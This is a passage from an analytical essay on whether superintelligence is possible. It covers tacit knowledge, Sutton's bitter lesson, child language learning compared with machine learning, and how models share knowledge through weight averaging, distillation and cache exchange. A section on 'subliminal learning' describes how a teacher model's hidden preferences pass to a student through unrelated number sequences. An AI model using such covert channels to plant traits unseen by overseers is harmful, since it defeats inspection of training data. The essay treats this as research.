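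Denning may be right that a network's knowledge of cats is quite unlike a person's. But superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, means outperforming people, and a system could do that with an unfamiliar kind of knowledge. A radiologist and a network might detect the same tumour by methods that can't be explained in each other's terms. To show that machines will fall short, Denning would have to name tasks that require the human kind of knowledge, not just describe the two kinds as alien to each other.

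### What survives of the argument

The sociologist Harry Collins has a more precise version. Gulick (2023) explains in *Machine and person* that Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds and argues that only collective tacit knowledge is beyond digital machines. The first kind is tacit only because nobody has spelled it out. The second is bodily, such as how to balance on a bicycle. The third, collective tacit knowledge, belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in the community's life. Riding a bicycle through traffic, for instance, requires a sense of what local drivers expect, which differs between cities and changes over time.

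Language models have made part of this argument out of date, because their training text records an enormous amount of social life and they can usually adjust their tone to the situation. Gulick points out that a machine no longer needs explicit instructions to match a human accomplishment, as long as it achieves the same goals, and he notes that Collins concedes this. But customs change, and a model's training text stops at some date. Developers can update the model by retraining it or giving it recent documents, but this is still different from the constant correction a person gets from colleagues and neighbours. Gulick also thinks that a general-purpose AI able to integrate all the needs and goals of a human life "resists development". A superintelligence would not have to live a human life, but it would need excellent social skills, so gaps in its collective knowledge could matter.

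More generally, a machine can learn unstated knowledge only if that knowledge affects something in its data or in the feedback it receives. A machine can learn to recognize cats because photographs of them are plentiful. But the signs that lead an experienced nurse to sense that a patient is about to get worse may not appear in any chart, in which case a system trained on charts cannot learn them. People could add cameras or other sensors, or record what happened to the patient later, but they would have to notice that something was missing. This is an obstacle for particular kinds of work, and it shrinks as people record more.

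### The bitter lesson

Hand-coding has also lost to other methods in fields where people could state much of what they knew. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes this history in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, most researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of possible moves. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, as Benzon also recounts, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers once programmed computers to look for edges and other features, but networks that learn their own features perform much better.

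Sutton finds that each time, researchers build in what they know, which helps at first and satisfies them, but progress then levels off. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so the breakthrough eventually comes from methods that can make use of more of it, chiefly search and learning. He concludes that the contents of minds are endlessly complex and that people should build in only the methods for discovering them.

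Cyc fits this pattern well, but four successes and one failure are too few to establish a general rule. Human knowledge also never disappeared entirely. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks still have some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. Proof checkers, which use hand-written rules of formal logic, now serve as verifiers for learning systems.

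The chess example also shows a gap in Benzon's reasoning. The 1997 machine beat the best player in the world, though nobody had programmed superhuman knowledge of chess into it and learning played little part. Its programmers wrote down the rules and some ways to judge a position, and the machine searched through possible moves to find ones they could not have found themselves. So learning is not the only alternative to writing the knowledge in, at least for problems with rules as clear as those of chess.

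It is less clear whether language models are an example of the bitter lesson. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton says they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he regards large-scale pretraining as a dead end for superintelligence, though he also said, "We just have to see". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

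These criticisms give little support to scepticism about superintelligence itself. Sutton thinks it is achievable, perhaps with a core design that fits in five pages of code, although he admits that reliable continual learning, a key ingredient, is still missing. He also distinguishes pure imitation from systems that can test their own results. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* quotes him as saying that several such systems, including AlphaProof in mathematics and Claude Code in programming, are "capable of true creativity and true discovery".

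Pretraining puts human knowledge into a machine, but not in the way Benzon and Lenat had in mind, because people supply text without having to identify the knowledge in it or write rules. Benzon's premise therefore remains true of today's models. Nobody is likely to build a superintelligence by writing down its knowledge statement by statement, and people who try will probably waste a lot of time. Builders will therefore need learning, search or both, and they will not be able to check what the machine knows by reading through a list, as Cyc's staff could. The premise does not limit what a machine can come to know through learning or search.

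## How far child development resembles machine learning

Benzon compared machines with children to explain why superintelligence was unlikely. Alan Turing (1950) had made the same comparison sixty-four years earlier, but as a reason for optimism. He proposed building a simple machine and educating it like a child, because he expected this to be easier than programming an adult mind.

### Turing's child machine

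Turing was partly answering Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She said that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Her objection resembles Benzon's premise about programming, since a machine that contains only its programmers' ideas cannot know more than they do.

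Turing replied that Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to credit the engine with originality, but did not show that every machine must lack it. He added that machines often surprised him, because people who write down some rules do not automatically see everything that follows from them. This reply is fairly weak on its own, since even a pocket calculator can give an answer its user did not expect. He makes a better point about learning machines, which change with experience. The teacher of such a machine will therefore often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and what the machine learns depends on much more than its original program.

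Turing also estimated how long it would take to program an adult mind by hand. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits to do well in his imitation game, in which it tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need fifty years (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 billion). That is 3,000 person-years, not far from the 2,000 that went into Cyc, which did not reach common sense.

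Turing wanted a "more expeditious method", so he proposed programming only the mind's state at birth and leaving the rest to education and experience. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The first child machine would probably learn badly, so the experimenter would change the design, teach the new version and see whether it learned better. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

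Turing also saw that rewards and punishments would not be enough. Each one gives the pupil roughly one piece of information, so the teacher also needs a richer channel such as language. Modern developers use both, training models on huge amounts of text in pretraining and with rewards in reinforcement learning.

Turing assumed that a machine would need about as much education as a child, but language models need far more. He also hoped that a child's brain was like a nearly blank notebook, but it probably isn't.

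### How much of a human mind builds itself

Piaget thought that children construct their understanding by acting on the world and noticing when their expectations fail. He based this on simple experiments. When he hid a toy under a cloth, babies younger than about eight months did not look for it, and he concluded that they did not yet understand that hidden objects still exist. When an adult pours water from a wide glass into a tall, narrow one, a typical four-year-old thinks there is now more water, while most children of seven or eight know that the amount is the same. Piaget organised such changes into four stages. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes them as running from sensation and movement in infancy to abstract reasoning at about 12 to 15.

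Later psychologists found that Piaget had often underestimated young children. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-old babies a screen that swung backwards like a drawbridge, with a box behind it. The babies looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the hidden box, as if they expected the box to stop it. Some researchers think the babies were reacting to simpler features of the display, so researchers still dispute when babies begin to understand that hidden objects continue to exist. Children's answers also depend on how adults set the task. When an experimenter spreads out a row of counters, many young children say the number has changed, but fewer make this mistake if a "naughty" teddy bear disturbs the row. Psychologists still generally accept that children build new knowledge on old, but many doubt that the whole mind moves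 through the stages together.

Spelke proposed that babies are born with some knowledge. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) summarises her hypothesis as saying that babies have innate systems for representing objects, space, numbers and agents. Others agree that a baby's mind is not blank at birth, but think that babies inherit only good ways of learning and acquire these ideas very quickly.

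Children also learn a great deal from other people. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that abilities such as deliberate reasoning appear first in conversation and shared activity, and that children later learn to use them alone. Children deprived of language provide some evidence of how much depends on others. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and many get no full language in their early years. Those who learn a sign language late usually remain less fluent in its grammar than people who signed from birth. Genie, a Californian girl whose father kept her in near-silent isolation until she was 13, later learned many words but never ordinary grammar. Her case is hard to interpret because she had also suffered severe abuse.

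Children sometimes supply more structure than they receive. After Nicaragua opened new schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, pupils with no common language created a sign language, and younger children who joined them made its grammar richer. But one child alone would not have produced this language, which took a community and more than one generation of pupils to develop.

Human minds build themselves only in a limited sense. Children construct their own understanding, but they use inherited abilities and rely heavily on other people's language and ideas. So depending on designers and human writing does not obviously prevent a machine from having a mind, or from surpassing human minds.

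### The genome calculation

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that AI researchers give learning too much credit for what animals can do. A colt walks within hours of birth, which leaves it little time to learn how. Much of an animal's ability comes from evolution and has to be inherited through its genome.

The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record. The total is 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 775 megabytes. An adult brain has on the order of 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its neurons. Storing even one bit per synapse would take about 16,000 times the genome's capacity. Identifying one neuron among roughly 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing the target of every synapse would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, around 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

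The genome therefore cannot specify each connection in the brain. The detail must come from other sources, such as experience, chance, or general rules of growth that apply to many cells.

Short instructions can produce large, orderly structures, so the calculation does not show that a newborn's brain is blank. A knitting pattern of a few lines can specify thousands of stitches, and a gene can guide millions of neurons of one type towards the same chemical signal. The calculation also does not show how much babies know, because 775 megabytes is only an upper limit on what the DNA sequence can record, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Even so, a few megabytes of well-chosen rules could help a child learn much faster.

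People sometimes say that a child only seems to learn efficiently, because evolution was its pretraining. This is partly right, since countless animals lived and died before the design worked. But the genome is too small to hold anything like the contents of a language model's training text, so evolution must have passed on something closer to Turing's initial program, including the rules for learning, than to a finished set of weights.

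### How much language each learner needs

Children learn to talk from far less language than developers use to train language models. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) reports that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and about 30 to 40 million at most by the age of three. Developers train even openly available models on trillions of words. The companies with the strongest models rarely publish the amount, but in 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, for its Qwen3 models. By the usual rule of thumb for English, that is about 27 trillion words, or about 675,000 times the 40 million that a three-year-old has heard at most. A model trained on one trillion words would have had 25,000 times as much language as that child.

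Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, points out that children take in visual data as well as language. He estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so the nerves have carried roughly 115 terabytes. That is similar to Qwen3's training text, which comes to around 144 terabytes at about four bytes a token. But raw size is a poor measure of information, since one moment of vision is usually much like the next. Sight also cannot fully explain how children learn language, because children born blind learn to speak too.

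Researchers have tested how well language models learn from about as many words as a child hears. In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

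*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed the results. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, compared with roughly 90% for individual people. This is impressive for systems without built-in grammar. But children process sentences much as adults do by about age five, when they have heard around 50 million words. Models also usually go through their training text several times.

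The models did much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. A child who moved the first one would say, "Is the man who tall is happy?" Models trained on child-sized amounts of text barely beat chance on such questions. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that children hear too few examples to learn such rules without inborn knowledge of grammar. Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM has neither refuted Chomsky nor proved him right.

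Making training text more like what children hear has not helped consistently. Models trained on transcripts of speech to children did about as well on grammar as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that many entrants ordered their training text, often from simple to complex, but that changing the network or the training goal worked better. Some of the 32 models matched the far larger Llama 70B on the grammar test BLiMP, but none reached human scores on a set of language-understanding tasks.

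Learning about the world seems to take more text than learning grammar. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an entry to the 2026 competition that got the top score on a test of basic world knowledge in the 100-million-word track. The entry scored 59.5%, while guessing would give about 50%.

### Why children speed up

Frank, a psychologist at Stanford University, found that children and small language models also differ in how their learning changes over time. He used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow in proportion to age raised to a power, κ. If κ is 1, each hour of language helps the child as much as the last, and if κ is larger, later hours help more.

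Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying "spoon" at 20 months. At 24 months the child is 1.2 times as old, and the odds of saying the word have risen by a factor of 1.2^κ. If κ is 1, the chance is now about 12%. If κ is 11, the odds have risen by a factor of about 7.4, and the chance is about 45%. Frank's estimates of κ for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and use it the next day.

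Frank then trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model design from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The models' κ stayed near 1. He suggests that children's learning speeds up because their memory and attention mature and they use the words they know to work out new ones.

This is good evidence that small models trained in the standard way learn less efficiently than children, though it comes from parents' reports of speech, and children may understand words long before they say them. It is weaker evidence about large models, since a modern chatbot can use an invented word correctly right after a single explanation. Charpentier and colleagues note that the internal mechanism behind this ability appears only after a model has been trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about a hundred times as much text as Frank's models had. Large models learn quickly only after training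 on far more language than any child hears, and they don't keep the new word when the conversation ends unless someone stores it.

### Learning from a child's point of view

In an experiment published in 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on what one child saw and heard, using 61 hours of video from a camera on the child's head. The network converted each video frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training moved the lists closer together when the frame and the words came from the same moment, and further apart when they did not. If adults often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the word and the sight of a ball end up with similar numbers.

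The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four pictures, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. It chose correctly 61.6% of the time for 22 common categories. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) adds that CLIP, a powerful model trained on internet images, got only 66.7% on the same pictures, many of which were ambiguous. The original network did less well on pictures from outside the child's world. Vong and Lake then trained separate networks on three children's recordings and tested them on 41 categories, with accuracies of 51%, 49% and 43%. The child whose recordings gave the lowest accuracy often wore the camera while the parents discussed things that were not in view.

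Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, repeated the experiment with 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. Their best network scored 81.6% on photographs of 60 common objects, but it used a vision system already trained on about 1.7 billion internet images. Networks with vision systems trained only on the children's videos scored far lower, even when the test pictures came from such videos.

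Only about a tenth of the utterances the children heard referred to something visible. When the researchers trained the best network on those alone, its score rose to 88.8%. Toddlers are good at following what a speaker is looking at, and those who do this well tend to learn words faster. The networks had no information about where speakers were looking, so they had to treat every remark as a possible description of the scene.

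Other work at Stanford suggests that machines can learn to see from a child's experience. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of head-camera video, equivalent to about three months of waking life. The network is given one frame and a tenth of a slightly later one, and must fill in the rest. To do this well, it has to work out which things moved and how. The researchers can then make a small change to the picture to test what the network has learned about objects. If they shift one patch of a cup and the network predicts that the whole cup will move, it has in effect identified the cup as one object.

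The network judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy, and it separated objects almost as well as systems trained on human labels. It did nearly as well when trained on only 132 hours of video from a single child. Two leading vision methods did much worse on the same kind of video, which suggests that at least part of the earlier failure came from the learning method. But the network is still far less capable than a toddler, since it predicts less than half a second ahead and cannot name anything.

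### Whether machines develop in the same order

If machines learned as children do, they might acquire abilities in a similar order. Aw and colleagues found that their network got most of its eventual skill at judging depth after 4.6% of training, at simple physics after 8.7%, at tracking motion after 17.4%, and at separating objects after 69.8%. The researchers warn that this apparent series of stages partly reflects how hard each test is, and nobody has yet given matching tests to babies.

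The evidence is mostly against the idea that language models learn words in the same order as children. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports that the order in which models learned words did not improve predictions of when children learn them, once the researchers accounted for how common and concrete the words were. In a second model from the team whose 2026 BabyLM entry scored highest on world knowledge, the order did not reliably correlate with children's, and in the competition's standard GPT-2 model the correlation was negative. One 2025 entry did particularly well on this measure, so some designs may learn words more like children than others do.

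*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) is more positive, reporting that language models appear to repeat a sequence found in the developing brain, where sound processing matures before the processing of words and concepts. This may be because any learner has to master the simple parts of language before the parts made from them, which would not mean that models and children learn by similar methods. The review also cites studies in which models used more complex language when simulating older children. These studies show what the models have learned about children's speech but reveal very little about how they learned it.

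In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) gave fully trained vision-language models the same six tasks as 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. In mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about other people's beliefs, small models tended to make the same mistakes as less able children, who were often younger, while large models tended to match more able children. But the children found addition easier than the models did, and fractions harder. All the models scored close to chance at recognising rotated shapes, including GPT-5.3, which got every mathematics question right.

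Chen and colleagues found an even greater mismatch in tests published in January 2026. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on college-level questions with images, but only 49.7% on visual puzzles suitable for young children, on which adults scored 94.1%. In a smaller trial, six-year-olds beat it by about 20 points. On puzzles that involve tracing tangled lines from end to end, it scored 13%. Newer models may well do better, but these results show that a machine can acquire advanced abilities without first mastering the ones that come early in childhood.

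This is further evidence against Benzon's claim that a machine must go through the cognitive ranks in order. A sceptic could reply that abilities without the usual foundations will be unreliable. They sometimes are, but this is a prediction about particular tasks, which one can check by testing the machines on them.

### Choosing what to learn, and keeping it

A child decides where to look, drops a spoon to see what happens, and asks questions. A network trained on video from a child's head camera gets the results of these choices without making any. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik regards this as a fundamental difference. She argues that children are trying to find out how the world works, while large models pass on what people have already found out. In a 2025 article in *Science*, she and three colleagues described such models as cultural technologies, comparable to writing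 and print, and argued that thinking of them as intelligent agents is a mistake.

In one experiment, Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy asked children, adults and the language models of 2023 to choose something to draw a circle with when no compass was available. The choices included a ruler, which is usually found near compasses, and a teapot, which has a round base to trace. Children and adults generally chose the teapot. The models chose it less reliably, and Gopnik took this as a sign that they depended on which things go together in text and had a poorer grasp of what the things could do.

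Gopnik is right that pretraining involves no curiosity, and her comparison with print explains a lot about pretrained models. But a model's origin in human text does not determine what it can do after further training. Reinforcement learning adds trial and error, and Claude Fable 5.2 has designed electronic devices that worked. The experiment also tested models that are now three years old. Gopnik and her colleagues qualified "cannot" with "(yet)" in their title, so they did not present the result as a permanent barrier.

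Interaction has not yet made language models learn like children. In 2025 BabyLM added a track in which small models could learn from a larger one. The winning model wrote endings to stories, and the larger model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. The approach worked, but models in this track generally did worse than those that learned only from text. However, the small model could not choose what to ask, so this is only a weak test of curiosity.

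Children also keep learning throughout their lives. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, and training it further on something new can erase some of what it learned earlier. Sutton thinks AI still needs reliable continual learning. Retraining and access to recent documents only partly make up for its absence.

Aw and colleagues provide some evidence that the problem is not universal. They trained one version of their network on a child's videos only once, in order of the child's age, shuffling the clips within periods of up to a day. It performed about as well as the version trained on them in random order. Vision may be an easy case, since a child's surroundings change slowly and the same objects keep reappearing. Learning a new profession without forgetting an old one is probably harder.

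### When slow learning becomes a limit

Most of these differences show that machines learn less efficiently than children, but they don't show how much machines can eventually learn. A person who read 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 300,000 years to read 27 trillion words. A developer can train a model on that much text in months. Such an inefficient method would be impractical for a child, but it works for machines because they process text so quickly.

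Inefficient learning becomes a limit when data is scarce. Nobody can collect a trillion words about a disease that has affected forty people, and a new branch of science has no textbooks. A machine that needed a huge new dataset for every subject would fail in such cases, while a good doctor or scientist could still make progress. Modern models can manage with less, because they use knowledge from other subjects and can learn a good deal from a few pages given to them. How well this works in a truly new field is an open question, and it matters more for superintelligence than how many words the models needed to learn English grammar.

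The other difference that could limit machines is their lack of continual learning. A system that cannot build on months of its own experience may do worse than the best people at work that depends on such experience, even if it starts out knowing far more. This is an obstacle for current models, but no one has shown that it applies to every possible machine.

Children are evidence that machine learning's inefficiency can be fixed. A genome of at most 775 megabytes, with an ordinary upbringing, is enough to produce a learner that needs only tens of millions of words. A compact design for fast learning therefore exists, though engineers have not found it. A sceptic would have to argue that this design works only in living tissue, and none of the experiments with children's words and videos shows that. Developers may not need the design if they can pay for one very long training run and then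 copy the results to other machines.

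## Whether machines can copy knowledge instead of rebuilding it

Every child has to learn arithmetic from the beginning, however well the parents know it. In *What's it mean, minds are built from the inside?*, Benzon left open whether two computers could avoid this by sharing their internal states. Research since then indicates that the answer depends mostly on how closely related the two machines are.

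### Copies of the same model

The weights that hold a model's knowledge are numbers in a file. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which a 400-gigabit network link can send in 40 seconds. Any suitable computer can then run the copy, which has every ability of the original.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, calls such knowledge immortal because it survives the destruction of the hardware. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him contrasting it with "mortal" computation, in which the learned values work only in one particular piece of hardware and are lost with it. Brains seem to be mortal in this sense. Even if a surgeon could read the strength of every synapse in a pianist's brain, the values would be useless in another person's brain because its neurons are connected differently.

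Copies can also learn different things and pool them. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, describes thousands of identical copies that process different data and average their weight changes. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in each of three copies. Training on separate data would raise it by 0.02 in the first copy, lower it by 0.01 in the second and raise it by 0.05 in the third. The average is a rise of 0.02, so all three copies change the weight to 0.52 and remain identical. Each step has the same effect as if one copy had learned from all the data in that step. Developers routinely train large models this way, but people cannot combine what they have learned by averaging their brains.

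Averaging works only while the copies are still very similar. Two networks that started from different random weights may do the same job but use different units for each part of it. Unit 7 might respond to fur in one network and to wheels in the other, and an average of the two would probably not respond properly to either. So Benzon's two computers could not merge their knowledge by averaging if they had learned separately from the start.

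Hinton sometimes makes the sharing sound more immediate than it is. He has compared digital copies to 10,000 people among whom "whenever one person learned something, everybody else automatically knew it". OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") correctly objects that today's chatbots do not learn in real time. It also raises the problem of one copy's experience pushing a weight up while another's pushes it down. That is less of a problem because averaging resolves such conflicts throughout training, although the averaged weight may not suit either copy's data very well.

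### Teaching one model with another

Models with different designs can't share weights, but one can learn from another through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. In the simplest version, the student learns to predict text that the teacher wrote. In a richer version, it learns to match the probability the teacher gives each possible next word. After "The cat sat on the", the text might show only "mat", while the teacher's probabilities might be 40% for "mat", 15% for "sofa" and almost nothing for "Tuesday", so the student also learns which other endings were reasonable. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got more consistent results with less training from the richer version, though they were passing on preferences, not skills.

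Distillation can work better than having the student learn a skill for itself. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. One of these students, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, solved 47.0%.

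A student model still has to adjust its own weights, so Benzon could fairly say it builds its knowledge from the inside. Distillation is closer to teaching than to copying. But the teacher model can supply millions of worked answers and the exact probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, which no human teacher can do. The student is usually somewhat worse than its teacher, partly because a small model cannot store everything a large one has learned.

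### Subliminal learning

Distillation can also pass on things that nobody meant to teach. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats or owls.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
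3. They throw out any answer that contains anything except numbers, and train a student on the rest.
4. They ask the student what its favourite animal is.

The student's training data contains neither the instruction nor any mention of the animal. But when Cloud and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student, the share of the student's answers naming owls rose from 12% to over 60%. The preference did not pass between models with different origins, such as from GPT-4.1 to a model in Alibaba's Qwen family.

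Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about models that start from the same weights. A simplified version goes as follows. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its preference. For any input, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and Δ is

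Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²,

which cannot be negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher's preference and usually moves it closer. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

Later experiments suggest that a shared starting point makes a big difference but is not necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports training two students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The student from Meta's Llama family did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Tang and colleagues found some transfer, though usually much weaker, between small models that differed in starting weights, training text or design. Among students whose preference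 rose above that of every comparison model, the typical rise was 35 percentage points if teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points if they had different starting weights and were trained on their text in a different order. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and another model, OLMo.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues could produce it only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and not by training all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, produced it by training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA is not essential.

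Skills can also pass between models in this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer ordinary questions unrelated to counting or spelling. A student from the same base model was trained on these answers, and its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The teacher scored 95.2%. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, stayed at about 9.5%.

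A student model can still learn what the outputs of a teacher from another family openly show. When Dubiński and colleagues trained the Nemotron model directly on letter counting, it reached 80.9%, though it could not learn the skill from hidden traces in unrelated answers. The limit on subliminal learning therefore applies to accidental transfer, not to teaching. Copying everything the teacher has, including whatever never appears in its answers, requires its weights.

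### Exchanging internal states directly

Benzon asked about sharing internal states, which is different from teaching. One kind of internal state is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text. Different models give the same sentence different lists, but *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a translator that converts one model's embeddings into another's. It was trained without any examples of the same text embedded by both models.

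Their method relies on the models having arranged meanings in similar patterns, as two maps of a country can show the same shape using different coordinates. They trained the translator to produce embeddings that resembled real ones from the second model, preserved the distances between texts, and matched the originals when translated back. In tests on batches of 8,192 texts, for most pairs of models, over 90% of the translated embeddings were closer to the right text's embedding than to any other. On medical records, which were unlike the training text, the figure ranged from 100% for some related models to 1% for one unrelated pair. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) extends this kind of translation to models trained on different kinds of data.

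An embedding summarizes a text but doesn't contain a model's intermediate computation. The key-value cache, a store of numbers that a language model builds as it reads and uses as it writes, contains more of it. Copies of one model can use each other's caches directly. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave one copy four made-up facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and asked another copy a multiple-choice question about them. The second copy received only the question and the first copy's cache. It answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs, compared with about 24% when the cache contained irrelevant facts. In this narrow sense, the answer to Benzon's question is yes.

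Different models generally can't read each other's caches without help. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, swapped caches between Qwen models of different sizes, and accuracy mostly fell to about the level of guessing. The exception was a model with 4 billion weights given the cache of one with 8 billion. It scored 83% on a set of science questions, compared with 87% using its own cache. Blending the two caches raised its score to almost 92%, slightly above the larger model's score.

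Researchers have therefore trained small networks to translate caches. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) reported in *Cache-to-Cache* that models connected this way were about 3% to 5% more accurate than models that exchanged text, and answered 2.5 times as fast. But Cheng and colleagues ran their test of made-up facts on one of the released translators and found no sign that the facts got through. The receiving model did about as well with the cache from the wrong question as with the cache from the right one. So better scores on ordinary tests do not prove that information has passed from one model to another.

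A newer method does seem to transfer content. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained their translator to reproduce the cache that the receiving model would have made from reading the text itself. They then had one Qwen model read school mathematics problems and a second model answer them from the translated cache alone. The second model got between 82% and 91% right, depending on the pair of models. Sending the problems as text would also have worked, so the experiment is better evidence that caches can carry content than that they work better than text. Translation from a Mistral model to a Qwen model also worked, but did worse than text on kinds of question that were not in the training data. Every pair of models needs its own translator in each direction, so ten models would need 90 translators.

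A cache holds what a model has just read or worked out, but the ability to do so is in the weights. Two machines that learned separately can therefore exchange some of the contents of their caches directly, but they still need distillation to pass on their abilities.

### How fast people and machines communicate

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has compared people and machines by dividing how fast each computes by how fast it communicates. The computer in his example did 10 billion operations a second and communicated at one billion bits a second, a ratio of 10. For a person, he assumed 10¹⁵ operations a second in the brain and 100 bits a second in speech, a ratio of 10¹³. People can therefore share only a tiny part of what goes on in their heads, and Lawrence calls human intelligence "locked in".

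His computer is now out of date. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second and typically has a 400-gigabit-per-second network link, so it does 2,500 operations for each bit it can send. That ratio is four billion times lower than his figure for people. Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, but even if his guess were a thousand times too high, the ratios would still differ by a factor of four million.

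Lawrence, a critic of Bostrom, thinks people became intelligent partly by having to guess what others were thinking, since they could say so little. If emotional intelligence comes from this limit on communication, a machine without the limit might never match people's emotional intelligence, and so might never surpass them in every respect. This is possible, but a machine that talks to people has to cope with their slow speech however fast its own connections are, so it would get plenty of practice at the same guessing.

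Hinton draws the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes him as telling the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their updates. At 100 bits a second, a person would need over 300 years to say that much. His abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* describes digital copies as "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". These figures count the bits sent, though, and many of those bits are redundant. Engineers have compressed such updates several hundredfold with little loss. Even with that compression, a person would have to talk nonstop for about a year to match a single exchange, and training involves a great many exchanges.

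### Why one childhood is enough

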